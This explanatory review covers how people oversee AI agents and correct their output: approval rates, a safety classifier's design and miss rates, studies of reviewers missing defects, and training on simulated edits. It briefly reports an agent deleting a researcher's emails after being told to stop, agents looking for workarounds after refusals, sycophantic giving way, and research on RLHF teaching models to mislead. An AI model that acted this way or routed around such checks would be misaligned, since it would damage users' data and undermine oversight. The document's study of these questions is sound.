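Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used *auto mode* by default, in which an automated classifier, instead of the user, reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic published the approval figures to support this change. Even before it, in June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The February figures on auto-approval describe an earlier version of the product.

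People intervene less when they hand over a task and review the result later. GitHub's Copilot can work this way and submit a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes for a developer to review. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 of Copilot's pull requests and found no human intervention in 58%. When developers did intervene, they went through a median of two rounds. Many of their requests were small and Copilot completed them quickly, but some developers had to repeat themselves. Developers who didn't intervene weren't necessarily satisfied, since they can also close a pull request without asking for changes.

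### Do agents ask more often than people interrupt?

Anthropic's autonomy study reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, by contrast, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and the agent stopped itself in about 3%, a share that Baumann and colleagues call surprisingly low.

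The two studies probably counted different things. Anthropic had Claude classify why it had stopped, and the reasons include offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and requesting a password or other access (12%). Baumann and colleagues illustrate agent stops with AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a set of options. Their data contain 8,601 calls to this tool and about 229,000 user messages. That is 3.8 calls per 100 messages, close to the rate they report for agent stops. If they counted only these calls, they missed any question the agent wrote as ordinary text at the end of its response.

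Anthropic's claim is also about complex tasks, while the SWE-chat figures average over tasks of every difficulty. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat and 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, so SWE-chat may contain more small requests. SWE-chat's agents stopped to ask questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted them to write or change code, but in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or a test. This fits Anthropic's finding that harder work leads to more questions.

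The sample could also matter, because developers who publish their sessions may write clearer requests than the average Claude Code user. But these developers interrupted about half as often as Anthropic's experienced users, who interrupted in 9% of turns, even though the two groups might be expected to behave similarly. The missing sessions may explain some of that gap, if people often interrupt just before giving up. The difference in period is a weaker explanation, since the rates in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September. Applying both definitions to the public SWE-chat sessions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

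In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions in code editors, found that in about 6% of cases developers set rules for the agent's behaviour, such as "if you encounter an error, stop and ask me".

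### What people keep

Developers can also correct an agent's mistakes without writing to the agent, and chat logs don't contain these corrections. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which draws on developers' accounts of supervising agents, reports that developers who find an error in review either send the agent new instructions or fix the code themselves, usually because the change is simple or they expect further prompting to take longer.

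SWE-chat captures some of the second kind because it compares what the agent wrote with what the developer *committed*, meaning saved to the project's history. Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. People deleted about 30% and overwrote less than 3% by hand. Agents rewrote another 8%, typically after pushback. When Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of the deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. These figures cover only the 48% of sessions that they could clearly match to committed code.

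They also divided the sessions by who wrote the committed code. In *vibe coding* sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of it. They counted security weaknesses by running Semgrep, which scans code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit.

| Coding mode | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that survived | Weaknesses introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 25.0% | – | 0.12 |
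| Collaborative | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues warn against reading the survival figures causally, because the higher rate in vibe coding could mean either that agents write better code when left to do everything or that users scrutinize it less. The security findings fit the second explanation but don't establish it. People may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, and one Semgrep rule, which flags references to outside automation code that can later change, produced a third of all findings.

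Users pushed back at about the same rate in every mode, so frequent pushback doesn't show that someone is reading the code. A person can object to what a program does on the screen without reading its code. Pushback reached 74% in a group of messages about user interfaces, perhaps because a misplaced button is easier to notice than a security weakness.

### What the user knows

Anthropic's expertise study also had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating covers knowledge of the task rather than of programming in general, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and catching a case it gets wrong. Similarly, the officer could know a lot about the town's buses and nothing about software.

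A typical message from an expert led to 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. Experts also recovered better when sessions ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Of the experts' troubled sessions, 15% ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of the novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, while the other groups abandoned 5–7%. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough to steer an agent fairly well.

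The comparison accounts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. However, Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, and a model judged success from the same transcript. A user whose corrections worked could therefore have received a higher expertise rating because the session went well. Testing users' knowledge before the session would avoid this problem.

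## Which errors people catch, and when correction works as oversight

The transport officer's correction worked because the officer saw the relevant output, recognised the error and objected in time, and the model complied. For the correction to last, later drafts also have to keep the lease payments. If each term below is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, the chance of a lasting correction is

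$$P = p_{\text{see}} \times p_{\text{recognise}} \times p_{\text{in time}} \times p_{\text{comply}} \times p_{\text{keep}}.$$

If correcting an error took five steps, and each step succeeded 80% of the time (an invented figure), only about a third of errors would be corrected. Users of coding agents push back in nearly half of their turns, but they can only push back on errors they notice.

### Failures that draw no reaction

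In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how often users say nothing when a model fails. They sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Three newer models tagged each turn with signals such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used only a summary of the tags to decide whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. On a test set of 10,000 conversations, its decisions about failures matched GPT-5.4's 94% of the time, though this doesn't measure how often either model would agree with people.

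Claude found failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user reacted, and in 9% the user reacted to some problems but missed others.

The 79% may include failures that users noticed but didn't mention. In 63% of all conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never replied to the model's answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing before getting what they wanted. This includes users who spot a mistake and close the window. In two other common patterns, the user seems to miss the error. Either they accept a confident wrong answer, or the model answers a different question and the misunderstanding goes undetected. In all these cases the model receives no correction, and a developer who counts complaints will miss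 most of the failures.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Nearly all the remaining failures were invisible, but no user read these responses, so that result provides little evidence about which errors people catch.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can test the result. Most of the evidence on pushback comes from coding logs, and so from a field where people are unusually likely to object.

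### Seeing the relevant output

A person can watch an agent closely and still not see what its actions will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

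Logs of an agent's work can mislead people in a similar way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, the Microsoft system with editable plans. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. In another task, which was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer.

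The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Such a display might have shown the officer "assumes the town will buy the buses" at the start. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the old display. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

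### Recognising the error

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well 248 participants checked the plans of a simulated assistant that handled everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, step in while the assistant carried it out, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one.

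In one task, the user wanted two currency exchanges. The plan put both in a single step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Nobody got the right result without editing, compared with 10–13% with editing. But editing made good plans worse. The average quality scores of the three correct plans fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 after participants had worked on them.

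Stepping in during execution clearly helped in only one task, a trip to Japan for which the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, correct results rose from 6% to 23%. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study is more useful as evidence that people trust plans that look orderly. It also suggests caution in assuming that the 39% of plans Claude Code users reject are the bad ones, since nobody has shown this.

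In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked the steps people took to check an agent's code. They gave 36 participants six short Python tasks and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a hidden defect but passed the tests provided. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results (39%), and they made all but two of those 28 fixes by the steps below.

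| What participants did | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Most people checked something, but many didn't test for the actual error. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

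In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% applies only to this set of defects.

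When a test failed visibly, participants readily identified the fault. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The extra care prompted by a failure may therefore not last, though the second figure comes from just six people. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers who supervise agents treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Developers who did that here would miss every one of these hidden defects.

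Training could make errors harder to recognise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, and people sometimes give high ratings to convincing mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that a model trained this way got no better at its tasks, but that people approved its wrong answers more often. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 experiments are now weak evidence that ordinary training makes errors harder to recognise.

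### Acting in time, and what an approval rate shows

A correction comes too late if the agent has already deleted the files. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An approval prompt is more dependable than such an instruction if separate software blocks the action until the user answers.

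The user then has time to refuse, but may not use it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's figure from August 2026 was 97%. Anthropic takes these rates as a sign that many people approve without reading, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the rates alone. Suppose a share $b$ of the proposed actions is harmful, and the user refuses harmful actions with probability $c$ and harmless ones with probability $f$. The approval rate is

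$$A = 1 - bc - (1-b)f.$$

If 1% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all actions. Someone who refuses 3% of actions at random approves 97% but stops only about 3% of the harmful ones. The approval rate therefore doesn't measure how well people catch harmful actions, and measuring $c$ requires knowing which actions were harmful.

To measure how often people catch harmful commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

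This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, although it comes from the company that sells the classifier. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), however, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A product that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust could therefore remove approval prompts for users who have stopped reading them.

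People did better in Yan's own experiment. The participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. They saw few prompts, and each one explained the action in plain language. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. For instance, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. That explanation is less convincing for the 35% who let it read private messages.

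### Getting the model to comply

Models often fail to use accurate feedback, and proposals the user has rejected can reappear in the final answer. Potts and Sudhof call one version of this the "death spiral", in which the model keeps producing much the same output despite the user's repeated corrections.

Refusing an action has a similar weakness. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way forward after a user denies a request. In auto mode, Anthropic tells Claude to respond to a block by looking for a safer approach, not by working around it. The system hands the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

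A model can also comply too readily. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models may treat a challenge as evidence that they were wrong and give way even when the person is mistaken. Someone who sees only the changed answer can't tell whether the model corrected an error or just gave way. If the officer objected to a correct payback calculation, the next draft might contain a new error with no warning. The model would be more useful if it explained its disagreement and left the decision to the officer.

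### Approving everything or reviewing a few actions

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, two of which are harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented. A reviewer who has to approve every action catches a harmful one with 60% probability during the first 20 prompts, 30% during the next 30 and 10% after that. If the harmful actions are equally likely to come at any point, the expected number caught is

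$$2 \times \frac{20(0.6) + 30(0.3) + 150(0.1)}{200} = 0.36.$$

Now suppose an automatic filter flags 12 actions and has a 90% chance of flagging each harmful one. The reviewer sees only those 12 and stays in the attentive range, so the expected number of harmful actions caught is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 1.08$.

| Arrangement | Prompts | Harmful actions stopped, on average (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
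| Reviewer approves everything and attention falls | 200 | 0.36 |
| Reviewer approves everything and attention stays at 60% | 200 | 1.20 |
| Reviewer sees only flagged actions | 12 | 1.08 |
| Filter blocks every flagged action, with no reviewer | 0 | 1.80 |

Reviewing a few flagged actions is better here only because the reviewer's attention declines. Given that decline, even a filter that flagged only 30% of harmful actions would do as well as reviewing every action. If the reviewer never tired, reviewing every action would be slightly better, because the filter misses some harmful ones. The calculation also assumes that flagged actions are as hard to judge as the rest, but a filter might flag mostly obvious dangers and let subtle ones run unreviewed.

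The last arrangement stops the most harm, but it also blocks about ten harmless actions. A reviewer can help by releasing those, as long as they don't release the harmful ones too. A reviewer who caught only 17% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, would stop 0.31 harmful actions on average and release most of the harmful ones the filter had flagged.

Part of Yan's experiment resembles the filtered arrangement. For one group, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. Participants in this group blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, no better than the 59.6% among people who saw every action. The result shows that people approve many questionable actions even when they have few to review. It doesn't rule out a benefit from filtering over hundreds of actions,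 because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

### Asking people less often

Reviewing only actions with serious consequences saves attention, and Anthropic's auto mode works roughly this way. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since developers can review and undo such edits. The classifier examines actions such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

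Users can also set the limits themselves in advance. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked 97 of 245 unrequested actions (40%), fewer than the group that was asked to approve each action. Yan added participants to this third group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one.

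Agents could instead ask for help when they are unsure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. For the systems to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Accuracy alone evidently doesn't determine how much supervision a system needs. The difference may come from how well each system identifies its own likely failures.

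Asking doesn't help with mistakes the agent doesn't suspect, such as the assumption about purchases in the first bus report. In Potts and Sudhof's test of newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without a needed clarification in 21.7% of responses, compared with 39.5% for the older models. Agreement among the models that applied this label was low (a kappa of 0.21), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

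Another model can help the reviewer or do some of the reviewing. The classifier caught 89% of the planted commands, far more than the testers did, but these commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), which didn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer the user's intent from the same incomplete instructions as the agent. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

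The help should also be independent of the agent. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from what the classifier reads, so that they can't bias it toward approval. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants instead asked the agent that had written the code to check it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers several of these conditions. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit each system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people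 generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The article sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. A system could have a clear display, an override and a stop button while its reviewer approves nearly everything. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. An assistant that drafts reports on buses would probably fall into neither group.

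## Training a model on simulated edits

Correcting a model works as oversight only if the model uses the correction well, which it has to learn through practice. In 2023, Faltings and colleagues published an early way to provide that practice without people, in which a simulated user corrects the model's drafts a few words at a time. Edits are among the easiest corrections to simulate, because a program that has the finished text can find useful edits by comparing the draft with it.

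### A user who has the finished text

The simulated user has a goal text $G$, which stands for the user's intent, and the model doesn't see it. The two take turns for up to $H$ rounds, starting from a blank document $A_0$. In round $h$, the simulated user compares the model's latest draft $A_{h-1}$ with the goal. A function $s$ scores how close they are, and the exchange ends if

$$s(A_{h-1}; G) > 1 - \delta,$$

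where $\delta$ is the difference the user will tolerate. Otherwise the simulated user edits the draft, producing $U_h$, and the model answers with a new draft $A_h$. The model does well if it gets close to $G$ in few rounds. Faltings and colleagues compare this to a student writing a paper with occasional feedback from an advisor, since the model writes most of the text and the user gives direction.

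Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single word. To find the edits, the simulator aligns the draft with the goal by pairing their words in order, preferring pairs with similar meanings. It measures similarity with BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context as a list of numbers.

Suppose the draft reads "The mayor bought new buses" and the goal is "The town leases new electric buses". Three words already match, so the simulator could replace "mayor" with "town", replace "bought" with "leases" and insert "electric". Making every edit would reveal the whole goal, so it makes only a few per round. It ranks the edits by how informative their words are, scoring words higher if they appear in fewer texts. "Electric" would come before a word like "the".

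Without further rules, the simulator might insert a keyword from the end of the text when the draft covers only the beginning, which people rarely do. Faltings and colleagues therefore tried two restrictions. *Adjacent* edits must be next to a word that already matches the goal, and *contiguous* edits must form an unbroken run.

### Learning from the model's own drafts

Faltings and colleagues trained the model by imitation learning. The expert it copies is very simple, because it knows the goal and writes $G$.

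Mistakes can compound when a model learns by copying an expert. Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of an expert and picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert met. One mistake can take it off the road, which the recordings don't cover, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. Over $T$ steps there are $T$ chances to make the first mistake, and each can lead to up to $T$ mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, that is four mistakes, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't compound.

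*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that deals with this problem. The model acts, and the expert shows what it would have done in each situation the model reached. The next version of the model trains on these examples along with the earlier data. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to $T$, provided the expert can recover quickly from whatever the model has done.

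In the editing task the expert can always recover, since it just writes $G$. However, this also makes the expert's own drafts nearly useless as practice. The expert finishes in one round and leaves the simulated user nothing to correct, so the model can learn to revise only if it writes some of the drafts itself. Faltings and colleagues draw each practice draft from a mixture of the expert $\pi^*$ and the model $\pi_\theta$,

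$$\pi = \beta \pi^* + (1-\beta)\,\pi_\theta,$$

in which the expert writes with probability $\beta$. This probability falls to zero during training, so the model increasingly practises on its own flawed drafts. Training minimises the loss

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\text{average of } \log \pi_\theta(G \mid S_h),$$

where $S_h$ is the history of drafts and edits so far. The average covers all the goal texts and the histories that arise when the mixture $\pi$ writes the drafts. The loss is low when the model gives the goal text a high probability in the situations it actually reaches.

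The target is all of $G$, even when the simulated user has revealed only three words of it. The model therefore learns to fill the gaps with likely words, and to invent facts it doesn't have.

Faltings and colleagues built their models from BART, a language model with 140 million parameters in its base version and 400 million in its large one. One type of model rewrote the whole draft each time. The other edited it word by word and determined when to stop, and it worked somewhat better. The input to both types marked the words the user had inserted, so that the models could avoid deleting them. Training for the word-by-word model also included some random edits that imitated the mistakes it would make later. The goal texts were about a million single sentences from summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

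### One published exchange

Faltings and colleagues printed two randomly selected exchanges. In one, the goal is "The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) begins again after a two-year shutdown." The simulated user starts by writing only "(LHC)" on the blank page. The model expands this into a sentence in which curators at the "Mars Space Telescope (LHC)" will launch in space the next month.

The simulated user replaces "Curators" with "The Large", and the model changes the subject to a "Large X-ray Telescope". Next, the simulated user deletes the ending and inserts "two-year shutdown". The model then writes that the telescope "will end a two-year shutdown", which is close to the goal except for the subject. The simulated user inserts "Hadron Collider", and the final draft reads "The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) will end a two-year shutdown."

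The model kept the user's words and connected them sensibly, but seven of the ten words in the final sentence came from the simulated user. A person who already had this sentence in mind would have finished sooner by typing it. A current model would probably recognise the collider from "(LHC)" alone, so the example is more useful for explaining the training set-up than for judging what such a system could do today.

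### Six edits at once or two at a time

Faltings and colleagues kept the number of edits equal in both versions, because a model that receives more help should write a text closer to the target. In the one-shot version, the simulated user made six edits on the blank page, and the model then wrote one draft. In the interactive version, the simulated user made two edits in each of three rounds, and the model revised the text after each pair.

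They measured the results with BLEU, which counts the words an output shares with a reference text. They used the version for single words. If $p$ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, $c$ the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference,

$$\text{BLEU-1} = p \times \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right).$$

The second factor penalises outputs that are too short. Ignoring punctuation, the final sentence about the collider shares eight of its ten words with an eleven-word goal, so it scores about $0.8 \times 0.90 = 0.72$. The same words in a random order would get the same score, because this version of BLEU ignores word order.

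Spreading the edits over three rounds raised BLEU by about 7 points out of 100. It also raised BLEURT, a metric that uses a trained model to compare meanings, by about 4 points. Faltings and colleagues then had crowd workers compare the two versions for 1,000 goal sentences, with five workers on each pair.

| | Preferred interactive | No difference | Preferred one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer in meaning to the goal | 53.5% | 9.6% | 36.9% |
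| More fluent | 40.9% | 15.1% | 44.0% |

Only 10.9% of judgements called the interactive version definitely better in meaning. Its slightly lower fluency may come from repeated revision.

This is good evidence that corrections help more when the user sees a draft before making them. The number of edits was the same, but in the interactive version the simulated user could skip anything the model had already guessed and use the next edit on something else. The comparison doesn't count reading time, though. A person would have to read several drafts instead of one, and for a long report that could take longer than making the edits.

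### Does the simulator have to match the user?

In another test, Faltings and colleagues trained models with different versions of the simulator, then tested them all with the same version, which made only adjacent and contiguous edits. Each model received three edits per round for four rounds.

| Edits the simulator made during training | BLEU in the test |
|---|---|
| The most informative ones, anywhere in the text | 0.76 |
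| Contiguous | 0.71 |
| Adjacent and contiguous, as in the test | 0.66 |
| Adjacent | 0.60 |

Training with the most informative simulator gave a better model than training with the one that matched the test. One plausible reason is that restricted edits carry less information. As Faltings and colleagues point out, a model that sees "Barack" can guess "Obama", so inserting both wastes an edit. However, this doesn't explain why adjacent edits alone gave the worst result. The scores have no error bars, and changing the amount of random noise in training moved BLEU up and down by several points with no clear pattern. A gap of 10 points is probably real, but the order of the lower three rows may be due to chance.

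The result suggests that a good training partner need not behave exactly like the eventual user. But it doesn't show that realism is unimportant, because the simulator used for testing was hardly more realistic than the others. Each simulator had the exact goal, never changed it, and made only correct edits. They differed only in where they were allowed to edit. The choice of training partner mattered much more in the flight-booking experiments of 2005, where the user models differed in whether they had a goal at all. There, the policy trained with the crudest model failed when it was tested with a better one.

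All the edits in this work were simulated, and people only judged the finished sentences. Faltings and colleagues chose word-level edits because people routinely make them, but acknowledge that real users may behave differently when they work with a model. The texts had at most 64 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), so the model never had to keep following a correction over several pages.

Assuming that the user has a goal text is also a strong assumption. The transport officer knew that the buses were leased but didn't have a finished report in mind, and someone who did would have little use for the model. Faltings and colleagues note that their framework could use several acceptable goal texts, or a general score for how useful a text is to the user, but they didn't test either.

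### Replacing the goal text with preferences

Some of the same researchers had earlier trained on real edits. *Text Editing by Command* (2021) used single-sentence edits from Wikipedia to train a model that revises text at a user's command. Like recorded conversations, these edits include no responses to the new model's drafts. Most later work on learning from edits has therefore used simulated users, now played by large language models.

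In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the simulated user and gave it a set of preferences instead of a goal text. The preferences depended on the source of the document. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages should be brief and in bullet points, and summaries of news articles should suit young children. The writing assistant, also GPT-4, was given neither the preferences nor the source. When asked to edit a draft, the simulated user always changed something, even if the draft was fine. The researchers fixed this by first asking it whether the draft satisfied the preferences and requesting an edit only if it didn't.

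The method, CIPHER, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. After a substantial edit, the assistant writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edit and stores the description with a numerical representation of the document. When a new document arrives, the assistant retrieves the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier documents (five in the best versions), merges these descriptions and adds the result to its instructions. A user could read and correct the stored descriptions.

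Gao and colleagues measured the user's effort as *edit distance*, the smallest number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited text. Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant that received the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER achieved most of the possible reduction for emails but less than half for summaries.

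Three people also edited a sample of the summaries, but Gao and colleagues told them which preferences to enforce, so this checks whether the text fits a given preference, not whether the assistant can learn what a person wants. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) tested a successor on the same two tasks and preferences. The successor did better than the earlier methods on summaries, but on emails the ranking depended on the metric. The paper warns that edit distance is a poorly correlated metric.

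In the original study, GPT-4 played both parts, so it was in effect guessing the reasons for its own edits. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested a simplified version with both GPT-4o and people as editors, who adapted summaries for an audience such as children watching television. With GPT-4o as the editor, two methods of learning from edits improved the drafts after one example, but more examples brought no further improvement.

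When people made the edits, showing the assistant earlier edits brought no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of preferences did, but only eight people used that method, and all of them seemed to have just cut sentences. Across the methods, the texts that people edited for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o, which rewrote more and in a more consistent style. Consistent, exaggerated edits are easier to learn from, so a simulation like this probably overstates how quickly an assistant can learn a person's preferences.

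The study is too small to show that the methods don't work with people. The analysis included only 30 of the 76 recruits, in groups of 8 to 13. Gröner and Chiou excluded those who finished in under five minutes or left the first summary unchanged. Some of these people may have been satisfied with the draft, as many real users are.

### Copying the edit or learning from the difference

CIPHER changes only the assistant's instructions. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) examines how to train the model itself. When a user edits a draft $y$ into $y'$, a developer can train the model to write $y'$, train it to prefer $y'$ over $y$, or use reinforcement learning to reduce the edit distance between its drafts and the users' edited versions.

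Copying $y'$ works well only if users fix most of what is wrong. Misra and colleagues assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning it into the ideal text. If $D$ is the distance between the model's outputs and the ideal ones, they prove that

$$D_{\text{edited}} \le (1-\gamma)\,D.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.1, this guarantees only that the edited texts are a tenth closer to the ideal than the drafts, and a model that copies them perfectly has no stronger guarantee. Learning a preference partly avoids this problem, because a partial edit still shows which of the two texts is better. The proof for that method assumes that users are more likely to edit a worse text into a better one than the reverse.

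To test this, Misra and colleagues made two simulated users from Qwen 3 32B, an open language model. The strong user applied all its preferences in every edit, and the weak user applied a random selection of them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on edits from one user or the other, and always tested it with the strong user. The table gives the average edit distance as a fraction of the response's length, so lower is better.

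| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Copying the weak user's summaries taught the model almost nothing, as the theory predicts. Preference training helped more when the edits came from the weak user, but when they came from the strong user, it made summaries worse than no training. Models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves, which may be part of the reason. Combining the methods worked best on summaries, but not on emails written for the weak user.

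These results agree with Faltings and colleagues that fuller edits make better training material. But the strong user was also the user in the test, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of informative edits from the benefit of training and testing with the same user. Misra and colleagues also tested the models with another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the user and found similar trends. They left a study with people to future work.

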